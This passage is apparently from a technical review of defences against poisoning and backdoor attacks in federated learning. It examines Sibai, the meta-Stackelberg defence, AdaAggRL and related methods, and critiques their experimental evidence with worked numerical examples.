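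Classifiers trained on simulated attacks can still learn new attacks through retraining, and Wan and Chen propose distributing each retrained network like a security patch. But someone must first notice the attack and understand it well enough to simulate it, and by then it may have affected many rounds. The server then has to run new simulations and retrain the network, for which Wan and Chen used 500 passes through the data. Retraining on old and new attacks together could also weaken the defence against the old ones, as it did with four attackers in their experiment.

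Two later approaches also start from simulated attacks. *Sibai* (Götz, Krauß and Dmitrienko, 2025) presents a few-shot classifier, and other defences use reinforcement learning against simulated attackers.

### Attacks unlike any training example

A classifier may fail completely against an attack that resembles none of its training examples. Suppose the server measures how much each update changes an early layer and a late layer of the model. Honest updates are near (1, 1), and the simulated attacks are near (1, 5). The classifier can separate them perfectly by flagging any update whose second number is above 3 and ignoring the first number, which is about the same in both groups. A new attack at (6, 1) then gets the same score as an honest update. An outlier detector would flag this attack, but it would also flag an honest update at (6, 1) from a client with unusual data.

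If a new attack doesn't affect the features the classifier has learned to use, the classifier may flag attackers no more often than honest clients. It could flag them even less often if their updates look more typical than honest ones on those features. None of the held-out tests above comes close to this case. They show that detection can transfer between attacks that change the model in similar ways, but the server's operator cannot know beforehand whether the next attack will do so.

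Wan and Chen's theoretical analysis has the same limit. They prove that their estimate is close to the honest average if the network's scores nearly match ideal ones, but acknowledge that this condition may not hold for a new attack. For such attacks, they suggest lowering the scale factor c, which prevents the server from wrongly rejecting honest clients by making the weights more equal, until at c = 0 the result is a plain average. However, lowering c weakens the defense against known attacks. When they removed the scale factor in an experiment on CIFAR-10, average backdoor accuracy rose from 8% to 61%.

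## Sibai, a few-shot classifier of client updates

Sibai (short for Siamese Backdoor Inspector) also trains on simulated attacks, but it learns to compare models instead of classifying them directly as honest or malicious. Götz and colleagues took its central component, the Siamese network, from few-shot learning, which aims to recognise new categories from a handful of examples. The server trains Sibai once, before the federation starts, and then applies it unchanged, so Sibai doesn't use one or two examples of an unseen attack to adapt to it, as a few-shot detector could.

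Götz and colleagues call Sibai a meta-classifier, meaning that it classifies other models rather than images or text. Researchers had already used meta-classifiers to infer properties of a model, such as its structure or facts about its training data, when Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) applied one to trojans, another name for backdoors, in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*. They trained it on "shadow models" they had built with and without backdoors. "Meta" has a different meaning in meta-learning, where a model trains on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. A meta-classifier need not learn anything after its training ends.

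### How a Siamese network compares two inputs

An ordinary classifier has one output for each category, so adding a category means retraining it. This is impractical for a face-recognition system that has to accept a new employee on the strength of one photograph. A Siamese network avoids the problem by learning how similar two inputs are. It passes both through the same encoder f, a neural network that turns each input into a list of numbers, and measures the distance between the results:

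D(a, b) = ‖f(a) − f(b)‖

To recognise the new employee, the system compares the face at the door with the stored photograph and accepts a small enough distance.

Training has to make distances small between inputs of the same kind and large between inputs of different kinds. Sibai uses triplets for this. Each consists of an anchor a, a positive example p that should be close to the anchor, and a negative example n that should be far away. The triplet loss is

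L = max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + m)

where m is a fixed margin. The loss is zero once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is, by at least m. Until then, each training step adjusts the encoder to pull the positive closer and push the negative away.

In Sibai, the anchor is a shared model, the positive is an honest client's model and the negative is a malicious client's. Suppose two numbers describe how far a client's model has moved from the shared model, the first for an early layer and the second for a late layer. The shared model is at (0, 0), an honest client with unusual data is at (4, 1), and a backdoor attacker is at (1, 2). The clients' Euclidean distances from the shared model are 4.1 and 2.2, so a detector that flags the most distant client would flag the honest one. With a margin of 1, the loss is 4.1 − 2.2 + 1 = 2.9.

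Training might lead the encoder to multiply the first number by 0.1 and the second by 2. The honest client would then be at (0.4, 2) and the attacker at (0.1, 4), at distances of 2.0 and 4.0. The loss is now zero, and a threshold of 3 separates the two. A real encoder can also combine its inputs in more complicated ways, but it still shrinks differences that are common among honest clients and enlarges those that mark an attack.

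### From a client's model to a flag

*Supplementary Material for Sibai* describes the steps in detail. For each client, the server does the following:

1. It cuts the client's model into slices, which appear to be its layers, with large layers divided further.
2. It shortens each slice with PCA, keeping a fixed number of components. Slices with fewer parameters than that keep all their information.
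3. It calculates each slice's Euclidean distance and cosine distance from the same slice of the shared model, and joins these numbers and the PCA components into one long vector.
4. The encoder, made up mainly of convolution layers, turns this vector into 512 numbers.
5. The server measures the distance between these 512 numbers and those for the model used as a reference.
6. A small decision network turns the distance into a value between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the client is malicious.

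The server removes flagged models before it combines the rest.

The supplement is inconsistent about the reference model. The training procedure uses shared models as anchors, but the supplement describes the network as taking two clients' models as inputs. Comparing a client's model with the shared model makes more sense for flagging individual clients, because a large distance between two clients' models would not reveal which one was the attacker's.

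If the reference is the shared model, a client's score doesn't depend on what the other clients send. The decision network also learns its distance threshold in advance, so the threshold doesn't change with the number of attackers, unlike the mean-error threshold in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*. The server therefore doesn't have to flag anyone in a round without attacks. But Sibai relies on the shared model being sound. If the model already contains a backdoor, later updates that only preserve it may look normal.

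The server fits the PCA before training and doesn't change it later, which could hide some new attacks. For example, if the models used to fit it differed only in a slice's first parameter and a new attack changed only the second, the PCA component would be the same as for an unchanged slice. The two distances would still reveal the change, as long as the server calculates them from the full slice, but not its direction.

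### About 520 simulated federations

Götz and colleagues trained Sibai on models from about 520 simulated federations, each with 11 honest and nine malicious clients. The simulations covered five attacks:

- Random label flipping is the only untargeted attack.
- The pixel backdoor uses a small coloured square in the corner of an image as its trigger.
- The blend backdoor spreads a faint noise pattern over the whole image.
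- The edge-case backdoor mislabels rare images that a model already finds difficult, in this case aircraft of Southwest Airlines, which the attackers label as trucks.
- The semantic backdoor reacts to something that occurs naturally in a picture, in this case cars in front of a striped background.

The malicious clients poisoned between 2% and 90% of their data. In some federations, all clients held similar data. In others, one class was over-represented, at three levels of severity. About one federation in eight had the most difficult kind of data, where each client's data can have a different distribution and some clients may have no examples of a class. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023) call this inter-client non-IID in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, and argue that earlier defences had been tested mostly on data skewed in a similar way for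 every client, which makes honest updates look more alike than they would in practice.

Sibai's training set includes honest clients with strongly skewed data as positives. This should reduce false alarms, because the encoder has to learn to place such clients close to the shared model.

The selection of malicious models was less representative. Götz and colleagues removed those with backdoor accuracy below 45%, because such weak backdoors lack the typical signs of poisoning and are unlikely to affect the shared model. This left 4,145 malicious models and 5,720 honest ones. The rule removed roughly 12% of the malicious models overall but nearly 30% of those with the edge-case backdoor. It probably made Sibai more accurate on strong attacks but left it with no training on weak ones. Weak backdoors can still do harm, because in a split backdoor each attacker's own model might react only weakly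 to the whole trigger.

The tests also differ from real use in their images. Götz and colleagues tested Sibai in new federations with new divisions of the data, but the backdoor experiments in the supplement use CIFAR-10 for both training and testing. A real server would have to simulate clients using a different dataset, and Sibai might then mistake ordinary differences between the two datasets for signs of poisoning.

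### No false alarms, but few honest clients

The supplement covers two main sets of tests, with 20 clients in each run. In the first, one class was over-represented at a level of 30%, the mildest of the three levels used in training. In the second, the attackers knew something about the defence and disguised their updates. Each set included heavy poisoning, where half of every attacker's data was poisoned, and lighter poisoning, where the share was between 4% and 40% depending on the attack. The counts below are calculated from the reported precision and detection rates.

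| Test | Runs | Malicious updates missed | Honest updates flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed data, heavy poisoning | 5 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 55 | 1.00 |
| Skewed data, lighter poisoning | 5 | 1 of 45 | 0 of 55 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Disguised attackers, heavy poisoning | 90 | 0 of 810 | 0 of 990 | 1.00 |
| Disguised attackers, lighter poisoning | 90 | 22 of 810 | 0 of 990 | 0.80–1.00 |

The overall detection rate in the last row is 97.3%. In the worst single run, Sibai caught six of the nine attackers, or 67%.

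Sibai raised no false alarms in 2,090 verdicts, but most of these probably concern the same few updates, so the result is weaker evidence than it would be if the verdicts were independent. Götz and colleagues used one random seed for all 180 runs with disguised attackers. The backdoor accuracies confirm the repetition, since the edge-case backdoor has an accuracy of 18.87% in nearly every run, no matter how the attackers disguised themselves. Once Sibai has removed all nine attackers, the server averages the remaining 11 models, and if these are the same in every run, the average is too.

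So the 180 runs may test little more than 11 honest clients. A detector with a 24% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 11 independent clients. The ten runs with skewed data seem to add only a few other honest clients. These tests can't establish that the true rate is close to zero, though it may well be.

The repetition matters less for detection, because the attackers did change from run to run. The detection rates are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests that each run covers a single round. The tests therefore don't measure how false alarms build up over hundreds of rounds. In every test, 45% of the clients are attackers. If Sibai scores clients independently, fewer attackers would not change its false-alarm rate, but the supplement has no attack-free run to confirm this.

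Götz and colleagues report that Sibai also detects attackers effectively when clients' datasets differ strongly. That would be a more important result than those in the table, because few honest clients stand out when the data are only mildly skewed. But the skew in the supplement's figures is too low to show how well the training on unusual honest clients worked.

### What the missed attackers did

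Sibai kept backdoor accuracy low even when it missed some attackers. The highest was 6.0% in any run, except with the edge-case backdoor, where accuracy ranged from 8.7% to 19.4%. Most of these higher values come from runs in which Sibai caught every attacker, and models without a backdoor also mistake some of the aircraft used in this attack for trucks.

The effect on ordinary accuracy was sometimes larger. In one run, Sibai missed a single attacker with a blend backdoor, and accuracy fell by 8.4% when the server averaged that attacker's model with 11 honest ones. The largest drop was 9.3%, in a run with the pixel backdoor. Götz and colleagues attribute it to three missed attackers, although the reported detection rate of 0.7777 corresponds to two. They describe the impact on accuracy as minimal, which seems to understate a drop of that size. But accuracy rose by up to 3.1% in other runs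 with missed attackers, so part of the variation may be chance.

The disguised attackers were also weaker than they could have been. They adjusted their updates to look normal by one common distance measure at a time, and in the supplement's tests they did not try to deceive Sibai's trained networks directly. Two years earlier, Krauß and Dmitrienko had argued that a realistic attacker would try to evade several measures at once, and they reported that such attackers got past all nine existing defences they tested.

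Sibai may be harder to deceive than a single distance measure, because its encoder combines many features and the attacker may not know its parameters. But those parameters are fixed, so an attacker with access to them could try to design updates that evade detection. Xu and colleagues addressed this risk in their own detector by choosing part of the meta-classifier at random when the detector ran and retraining the rest to fit. Against attackers who knew the whole system, this version reached an AUC of about 0.90, compared with an average of 0.97 for the basic version against ordinary attackers. The supplement gives no comparable figure for Sibai.

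### Comparison with eight defences

Götz and colleagues report that Sibai outperforms eight recent defences in F1 score, poisoning prevention and consistency across difficult settings. The F1 comparison can cover only five of them, because FoolsGold, the trimmed mean and the trimmed median (which relies on the middle values of each parameter) don't flag clients.

| Defence | Basis for an F1 score | Running time per round |
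|---|---|---|
| Sibai | Flagged clients | 5.27 s |
| MESAS | Flagged clients | 37.25 s |
| Krum | Discarded clients | 5.61 s |
| Multi-Krum | Discarded clients | 5.70 s |
| HDBSCAN | Flagged clients | 0.18 s |
| FLTrust | Clients with a weight below 0.09 | 25.8 s |
| FoolsGold | None | 0.17 s |
| Trimmed mean | None | 0.61 s |
| Trimmed median | None | 0.03 s |

HDBSCAN is a standard clustering algorithm, used here to group clients by cosine distance. MESAS is probably the most relevant competing method. Krauß and Dmitrienko, two of Sibai's three authors, also developed MESAS. It checks each client's model against six hand-picked measures in turn and uses statistical tests to decide whether a deviation indicates an attack. Both methods are designed to handle clients with very different data and attackers who know the defence. Sibai replaces the hand-picked measures with learned ones and takes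 about a seventh of the time.

Krum and Multi-Krum could not have done well on F1, even with a perfect ranking of the clients. Krum discards 19 of the 20 clients. If these include all nine attackers, they also include ten honest clients, which gives an F1 of 0.64. Flagging every client would score 0.62. Götz and colleagues set the share of clients for Multi-Krum to 0.3. If this means that it keeps six models, its best possible F1 is 0.78. Beating these scores shows that Sibai doesn't have to discard a fixed number of clients, but it is weak evidence that Sibai recognises attackers better.

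Götz and colleagues treated FLTrust more favourably. They had noticed that it gave obviously malicious models weights of 0.08 or less, so they set the cut-off just above that, at 0.09. A different cut-off would change FLTrust's F1 score but not its effect on the shared model.

The eight do not include FLAME, FLDetector, DeepSight or SafeFL, and Dou and colleagues did not include Sibai in their comparison of detectors. FLTrust appears in both comparisons, but the tests differ too much to use its results to rank the other systems against each other. Sibai's lack of false alarms therefore cannot be compared with SafeFL-CL's false-alarm rates from attack-free training.

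The running times exclude most of the computation Sibai needs. Training the two networks took 23 hours and 40 minutes, or about half an hour per pass through the data. Before that, the server has to simulate about 520 federations, which means training more than 10,000 client models.

### A fixed comparison

Sibai's encoder, decision network and PCA stay fixed after training, so it doesn't adapt when a new attack appears. It could detect an unseen attack only through transfer, if the attack moves a client's model away from the shared one in a way that the encoder already treats as suspicious.

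The supplement doesn't test this on a new type of attack, since all five attacks in its tests also appear in the training set. The runs with skewed data and lighter poisoning reuse exact settings from training, including the share of poisoned data. The training set also included both kinds of disguise, but at one intensity, while the tests used nine.

The tests included one new combination, disguised backdoor attackers with lighter poisoning. The training set contained disguised backdoor attackers only with heavy poisoning. Sibai missed 20 of the 648 malicious updates in the runs with the new combination, or about 3%. This shows that it can combine what it has learned about two features of an attack, which is a much smaller generalisation than recognising a new type of attack.

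The evidence of transfer is better for the meta-classifier of Xu and colleagues. They drew the settings for each shadow model at random from a broad distribution, rather than training on a short list of attacks, to cover as many kinds of backdoor as possible. The classifier also detected backdoors from attack strategies outside that distribution. A second version, trained only on clean models, worked well in some cases but failed in others, much like the outlier detectors that learn only from honest updates.

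Their task was easier in one important respect, because they judged finished models, one at a time, from each model's outputs on ten chosen inputs. A federated learning server judges models during training, when the clients' different datasets may still move them in different directions. The result therefore shows that fixed meta-classifiers can transfer to new attacks, but it doesn't show that Sibai does. Training Sibai on attacks from a broader distribution would be an obvious way to improve its chances of transferring.

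Siamese networks could also support real few-shot detection. After a new attack, the server could keep one of the malicious models as an additional reference and flag any client whose model is close to it. In *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning*, Chen, Golubchik and Paolieri (2020) proposed a related defence for a model's inputs rather than clients' updates. Their system classifies an input by comparing its features with a small set of labelled examples, so what it can recognise depends on those examples. They developed it after finding that a model's ability to adapt did not protect it enough, because backdoors could survive further training on clean data.

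To use this extension with Sibai, someone would first have to identify a malicious model and label it correctly. The extension would also work only if the encoder had preserved the differences between malicious and honest models. In the earlier example, the encoder shrank the first number to a tenth because that number varied among honest clients. Suppose a new attack produces a model at (6, 1). The encoder moves it to (0.6, 2), which is 2.1 from the shared model and below the threshold of 3. The honest client with unusual data is at (0.4, 2), 0.2 from the malicious model, so a server that flagged everything near the new reference could easily flag that client as well. To separate the two reliably, the server would have to retrain the encoder with examples of the new attack.

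## A meta-learned defence that adapts during training

*Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence that, unlike Sibai's, keeps learning during live training. The server pre-trains it on simulated attacks and then adjusts it to the real attack over about a tenth of the live rounds.

This is meta-learning in the full sense, but the system does not detect malicious clients. The server changes how it combines their updates and repairs the shared model, so the experiments measure only harm to the model.

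### The leader and the follower

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. Here the server is the leader, because it has to choose a defence before the type of attack is known, and the attacker is the follower. In each round, the server's choice and the attacker's updates together determine the next shared model. The server's reward is higher when that model is more accurate and reacts less to backdoor triggers.

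The server chooses its defence using a policy, a small neural network with parameters θ. The attacker has its own policy, φ, and an attack type, ξ, that is hidden from the server. J(θ, φ, ξ) is the server's total reward over a run of rounds, with later rounds counting slightly less. Some attackers follow a fixed strategy whatever the server does. Others adapt to the server's policy, and φ* is their best response to it.

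If the server knows only a prior distribution over attack types, the standard solution is the policy with the highest average reward:

max over θ of E[ J(θ, φ*, ξ) ]

That policy is a compromise between attack types, and it stays a compromise throughout training, even though the rounds themselves provide evidence about the type. Li, Li and colleagues instead look for the policy that does best after it has adapted:

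max over θ of E[ J(θ + η∇J(θ), φ*, ξ) ]

Here ∇J(θ) is the direction in which the reward rises fastest, estimated from several rounds against the actual attacker, and η is the step size. This is MAML's objective with a reward in place of an error and with an added opponent who responds to the adapted policy.

The two objectives can lead to very different policies. Suppose a defence has one setting, θ, and faces one of two equally likely attacks. Attack A does harm equal to θ², so the best setting against it is 0. Attack B does harm equal to 4(θ − 1)², so the best setting is 1. One adaptation step subtracts 0.1 times the slope of the harm from θ.

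| Starting setting | Harm from A before adapting | Harm from B before adapting | Harm from A after one step | Harm from B after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 2.56 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

A server that can't adapt should choose 0.8, where the two harms total 0.80, compared with 2.60 at 0.2. If the server can adapt, it should start at 0.2, because one step then reduces the total to 0.13, compared with 0.42 when starting from 0.8. The slope under attack B is steep, so a single step covers most of the distance to the best setting for that attack. Steps against attack A are short, so it helps to start close to the best setting for A. But until it adapts, a server that starts at 0.2 is badly exposed to attack B.

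### Rehearsing on generated data

The server can't train the defence on the clients' data, so it builds a substitute dataset. It starts with root data, 100 images for MNIST or 200 for CIFAR-10, and rotates and recolours these images to make many altered copies. For CIFAR-10, it makes 50,000 copies, or 250 for each original. A generative model trained on the copies then produces the images for a simulated federation.

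These images are too poor to train the shared model directly. When Li, Li and colleagues tried this, accuracy was 0.57 on MNIST and 0.38 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.90 and 0.71 for ordinary federated training without an attack. But a policy may not need realistic images, as long as attacks affect the simulated model roughly as they affect the real one.

Pre-training runs for 100 iterations. In each iteration, the server draws ten attacks from the prior, simulates a federation of ten clients under each attack, and adapts its policy to each attack for ten steps. It then moves the starting policy towards the adapted ones, using Reptile to avoid second derivatives. Each simulation lasts 200 rounds for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10, so pre-training takes at least 200,000 simulated rounds for MNIST and 500,000 for CIFAR-10.

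The defence has two main versions. The first, meta-RL, trains the defence against fixed attacks from the literature. The second, meta-SG, trains it against attackers that use reinforcement learning to improve their own policies by trial and error while the server improves its own. Li, Li and colleagues use these learned attackers as stand-ins for unknown attacks, because an attacker free to send any update could in principle imitate any other.

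Meta-SG's accuracy depends on the size and balance of the root data. On MNIST under an untargeted attack, it was 0.90 when the server had 100 images, 0.85 with 60 and 0.69 with 20. The set of 20 contained no examples of two of the ten digits. With 100 images of which 70% showed the same digit, accuracy was 0.76.

It's unclear where the root data come from. The main text describes them as a random sample of the clients' data, but in the appendix the server reconstructs them from the first 20 rounds of updates by gradient inversion, a search for images that would have produced the observed updates. The server also reconstructs 32 images per round while it adapts, and blurs them to protect the clients' privacy. This defence would therefore let the server recover some of the information that federated learning is supposed to keep on the clients' devices.

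### Three numbers and no flags

A policy that set every parameter of the shared model would be far too large to train. Li, Li and colleagues give theirs only the last two hidden layers of the shared model as input, and its output is three numbers:

- The first is the maximum length of an update. The server shortens anything longer.
- The second is the share of extreme values that the trimmed mean discards for each parameter.
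- The third is the strength of a repair to the shared model after aggregation. The repair either limits how strongly neurons can respond (NeuroClip) or switches some of them off (Prun).

A single parameter illustrates the effect of the first two numbers. Suppose four honest clients send +2, +1.5, +1 and +0.5, and an attacker sends −20. The plain average is −3, which moves the parameter in the wrong direction. With a maximum length of 2, the attacker's value becomes −2 and the average rises to +0.6. If the server also discards the highest and lowest values, the average is +1, close to the honest average of +1.25.

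The server has nearly undone the attack without identifying the attacker. It has discarded one malicious value and one honest value, and for the next parameter it may discard values from two other clients. The meta-Stackelberg defence combines what Zhang and colleagues call robust aggregation with repairs to the model. It has no detection, miss or false-alarm rate, and none can be calculated from its results.

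Honest clients with unusual data can still lose influence under this system, even though it can't expel them. Their values are more likely to be extreme, so the trimmed mean discards them more often. Li, Li and colleagues do not measure how much of each honest client's update remains after trimming.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The main experiment used 100 clients, and the server drew ten per round. The table compares meta-RL with plain averaging and with FLTrust plus NeuroClip, the strongest hand-tuned combination against most of the attacks. Each cell gives the shared model's accuracy, followed by backdoor accuracy. IPM and LMP are untargeted attacks. IPM manipulates the direction of the combined update, while LMP uses optimisation to calculate harmful updates.

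| Attack | Plain averaging | FLTrust + NeuroClip | Meta-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 / 0.10 | 0.71 / 0.11 | 0.71 / 0.10 |
| IPM | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.67 / 0.10 | 0.69 / 0.06 |
| LMP | 0.11 / 0.12 | 0.71 / 0.10 | 0.71 / 0.04 |
| Ordinary backdoor | 0.71 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.11 | 0.71 / 0.01 |
| Split backdoor | 0.70 / 0.78 | 0.66 / 0.99 | 0.67 / 0.28 |
| IPM + ordinary backdoor | 0.31 / 0.82 | 0.68 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.00 |
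| LMP + split backdoor | 0.11 / 0.18 | 0.60 / 0.84 | 0.69 / 0.21 |

Meta-RL's clearest advantage is against the split backdoor, where it reduced backdoor accuracy from 0.78 to 0.28 while lowering ordinary accuracy by 0.03. More than a quarter of triggered images were still classified as the attacker wants. In the last row, plain averaging has a slightly lower backdoor accuracy than meta-RL, but only because LMP has left its model hardly better than guessing among ten classes.

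It helps to tune several defences at once because a single defence, adjusted by hand, weakened the split backdoor only at settings that also sharply reduced ordinary accuracy. Limiting updates to a length of 0.2 left ordinary accuracy at 0.63 and backdoor accuracy at 1.00. A limit of 0.05 reduced backdoor accuracy to 0.44, but ordinary accuracy fell to 0.36. NeuroClip left the backdoor intact except at its strictest setting, which removed it but cut ordinary accuracy to 0.25.

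The defence needs both pre-training and adaptation. Under IPM, the pre-trained policy alone gave an accuracy of 0.13, no better than plain averaging. Adapting from a random starting policy gave 0.38, and combining pre-training with adaptation gave 0.69. The pre-trained policy is therefore useful mainly as a starting point for adaptation, as in the example with two attacks, and gives a server little protection until it has adapted.

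However, Meta-RL had already been trained against all four individual attacks in the table, so only the two combinations were new. The appendix captions also indicate that pre-training used pieces of the same backdoor triggers.

Li, Li and colleagues fixed the initial model and the random seeds so that every defence was tested with the same selection of clients. That makes the comparison fairer, but they don't report how much the results vary between seeds, so a gap as small as 0.67 versus 0.69 under IPM could be chance. One entry also looks like a copying mistake, since the results for FLTrust with NeuroClip under the ordinary backdoor match those under no attack to four decimal places.

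The set-up is also unclear, because the main text gives defaults of 10 untargeted attackers and moderately uneven data, while the appendix gives 20 attackers and evenly divided data.

### Attacks missing from pre-training

How well the defence handles an unseen attack depends on which attacks it was trained against beforehand. Meta-RL was trained only against fixed attacks. When faced with an attacker that used reinforcement learning, it adapted slowly on MNIST and failed to adapt on CIFAR-10. Meta-SG was trained against learned attackers and adapted quickly to LMP, which it had not seen. It did only slightly worse than a third version that was also trained against LMP.

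Training against learned attackers and testing on a fixed attack therefore worked much better than the reverse. This supports using strong, flexible attackers as stand-ins, at least for untargeted attacks.

Another test on MNIST is less informative. Meta-SG's accuracy was 0.865 against the learned attacker from its pre-training, 0.869 against an unseen adaptive form of LMP and 0.872 against an unseen learned attacker. But the unseen learned attacker was a restricted form of the one from pre-training, able to adjust one number instead of three, so a defence that works against the original should also work against it.

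Meta-SG was also tested on MNIST against ordinary and split backdoors, neither of which was included in its pre-training. Backdoor accuracy was 0.01 for the ordinary backdoor and 0.23 for the split one. The second result was no better than the 0.22 of CRFL, an existing defence that limits the length of updates and adds noise.

The results were worse when the server lacked basic facts about a backdoor. Li, Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a backdoor attacker that used reinforcement learning:

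| What the server knew | Result |
|---|---|
| The trigger, the target class and the clients' true data | The defence removed the backdoor's influence and kept accuracy high |
| The trigger, but not the target class | Protection was unstable, because the policy sometimes guarded the wrong class |
| The target class, but not the trigger | Backdoor accuracy was still nearly 50% at the end of training |

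The last two cases are closer to real use, where the server may know neither. In the third case, the server had trained against artificial triggers designed to do the most damage, but this did not prepare it well enough for the attacker's simple fixed pattern.

The defence probably fails because its policy learns from an estimated reward. The server estimates how vulnerable the model is by applying its own simulated triggers to its own images. If the real trigger is different, a policy can earn a high reward while the backdoor survives. The server would have no sign of the problem, and more adaptation to the same reward might not help.

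Li, Li and colleagues partly solve this by reconstructing the trigger during training. The server searches for a small pattern that changes the shared model's answers and adds it to its reward estimate. They report nearly 70% mitigation but do not define the percentage. The improvement comes from better information about the attack, which meta-learning alone did not provide.

The defence does better when only the number of attackers is unknown. Li, Li and colleagues pre-trained it on LMP with between 5% and 50% attackers and tested it with 20%, 30% and 40%. In all three cases, it was more accurate than both Krum and a combination of length limits and the median. This avoids having to specify the number of attackers in advance, although all three test percentages fell within the pre-training range.

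### What the theory guarantees

Li, Li and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward the defence can lose against an unseen attack. The more the sequences of events produced by that attack overlap with those produced by the practised attacks, the closer the expected reward must be to its average in pre-training.

The bound soon becomes too loose to be useful. In the MNIST simulations, rewards are at most 1 per round, so the discounted total over 200 rounds is at most about 87. If 10% of the probability lies on sequences that the practised attacks do not match, the bound allows a loss of 8.7. If there is no overlap, it allows a loss of the full 87.

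The measure of overlap, called total variation, also ignores how similar two different sequences are. If an attacker always sends slightly longer updates than a familiar attacker does, the two never produce the same sequence. Total variation then puts the two attacks as far apart as possible, although the same defence might work equally well against both. A server also can't calculate the distance to an attack it has never seen. The bound is a reason to practise on a wide range of attacks, but an operator can't use it to judge whether the range is wide enough.

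A second theorem gives the amount of training needed to reach a solution within an error ε. The number of iterations is proportional to 1/ε² and the number of samples per iteration to 1/ε⁴, the same rates as in *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning*. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many iterations with 16 times as many samples in each, or 64 times as many samples in total. The solution satisfies only a necessary condition for an equilibrium, so it may not be the best policy.

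The theorem also assumes that whatever the attacker gains, the server loses. This fits untargeted attacks, but a backdoor attacker, like the server, usually wants the model to stay accurate on ordinary inputs. The analysis covers a version of the algorithm with second derivatives, whereas the experiments used Reptile.

### Adaptation measured in rounds

Li, Li and colleagues describe the adaptation as quick. The server updates its policy for 50 of 500 rounds on MNIST and for 100 of 1,000 on CIFAR-10. This is faster than retraining a classifier on a new attack, but slower than using a detector that judges every update as it arrives. They don't separately report how much damage an attack does during these rounds, when the policy is weakest.

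Many of the rounds also contain nothing to adapt to. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random, the chance that it draws no attacker is

(90/100) × (89/99) × … × (81/91) ≈ 0.33

About a third of rounds therefore have no attackers, so only about 33 of the 50 adaptation rounds on MNIST include one. Most of the backdoor experiments had only five attackers, which leaves 58% of rounds without any. The server would then see malicious updates in about 42 of its 100 adaptation rounds on CIFAR-10. A backdoor from an earlier round can persist in the shared model and still affect the reward, but the defence has much less to learn from when a sign-flipping attacker is absent.

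If no attacker took part in a round, the procedure for reconstructing data requires the server to reuse an older estimate of the combined update. A real server couldn't do this, because it doesn't know which rounds are free of attackers and this defence gives it no way to find out.

The count of live rounds also excludes some of the adaptation. The appendix sets adaptation runs at 100 rounds for MNIST and 200 for CIFAR-10, twice the number of live rounds available in each case. At least part of the adaptation must therefore happen in simulation, presumably while the server waits for clients to respond, which Li, Li and colleagues note can take up to ten minutes.

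After the adaptation period, the policy still reacts to changes in the shared model but no longer learns. If an attack began in round 200 on MNIST, the server would be using a policy that had adapted during 50 rounds without an attack. The server could start adapting again, but it would first have to detect that the attack had changed.

### Learning to weight individual clients

Other defences use reinforcement learning to judge clients individually. AdaAggRL, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning*, assumes that an honest client's data stay much the same from round to round. The server uses gradient inversion to reconstruct 16 rough images from each client's update. It then calculates four values for the client:

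1. how well the reconstructed images explain the update;
2. how similar they are to the client's previous images;
3. how similar they are to the average of all participating clients' images;
4. how similar the client's previous images are to that average.

A learned policy chooses how much weight to give each of the four values and sets a threshold between 0 and 1. The server combines the values into a score for each client and ignores any client whose score is no higher than the threshold times the best score. For example, if three clients have normalised scores of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 and the threshold is 0.5, the cut-off is 0.225 and the server ignores the third client. Because the cut-off depends on the best score, the server can keep every client in an attack-free round if their scores are close together.

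The server also keeps a suspicion count for each client, which rises by one whenever the client falls below the cut-off and otherwise drops by one, to a minimum of zero. The higher the count, the less weight the client gets. An honest client can therefore recover from an occasional false alarm, but a client that falls below the cut-off in most of its rounds will lose nearly all its influence.

Unlike the meta-Stackelberg defence, AdaAggRL in effect flags clients, so its detection and false-alarm rates could be measured, but Wang and colleagues report only the shared model's accuracy. They tested untargeted attacks with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and ten clients per round. Against an attacker that used reinforcement learning, AdaAggRL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.75, compared with 0.65 for FLTrust, the best alternative. On unevenly divided MNIST it was 0.96, while no other defence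 reached 0.50. Like Li, Li and colleagues, they fixed the random seeds.

Without an attack, AdaAggRL was about as accurate as plain averaging. As with FLDetector, this is weak evidence that it raises few false alarms. Each client's data also stayed fixed, so the tests don't show how AdaAggRL treats honest clients whose data change.

AdaAggRL learns a policy by reinforcement learning, but its objective doesn't reward quick adaptation to a new attack, so it isn't meta-learning in MAML's sense. Wang and colleagues don't describe a test on an attack type withheld from training and did not compare AdaAggRL with the meta-Stackelberg defence.

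In a simpler approach, a learned agent chooses between existing aggregation rules. The agent in *FedStrategist* (2025) chooses plain averaging, the median or Krum based on how similar the updates are and how much they vary. With five malicious clients among 20, Krum failed completely when the clients' data were very uneven, and the agent learned to avoid plain averaging under attack. Like the meta-Stackelberg defence, *FedStrategist* does not flag malicious clients.

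*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025), which uses another form of reinforcement learning, does report detection quality. In its baseline experiment, the shared model's accuracy rose from 19% in round 1 to 62% in round 50, but backdoor accuracy also rose, from 1% to 43%, and the AUC for separating malicious from honest clients fell from 0.73 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The AUC varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 in both the first and last rounds, but its average did not exceed 0.56 in any reported round from round 15 onwards.

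## Meta-learned client weights and entropy screening

The meta-Stackelberg defence learns settings that apply to every client. Two systems from 2026 instead learn a weight for each client's update. FedAOT, which Das and Sen present in *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, sets the weights by how each client affects the shared model's error on root data. The other system, FLEML, also gives each update an anomaly score based on entropy, so it combines outlier detection with a form of meta-learning.

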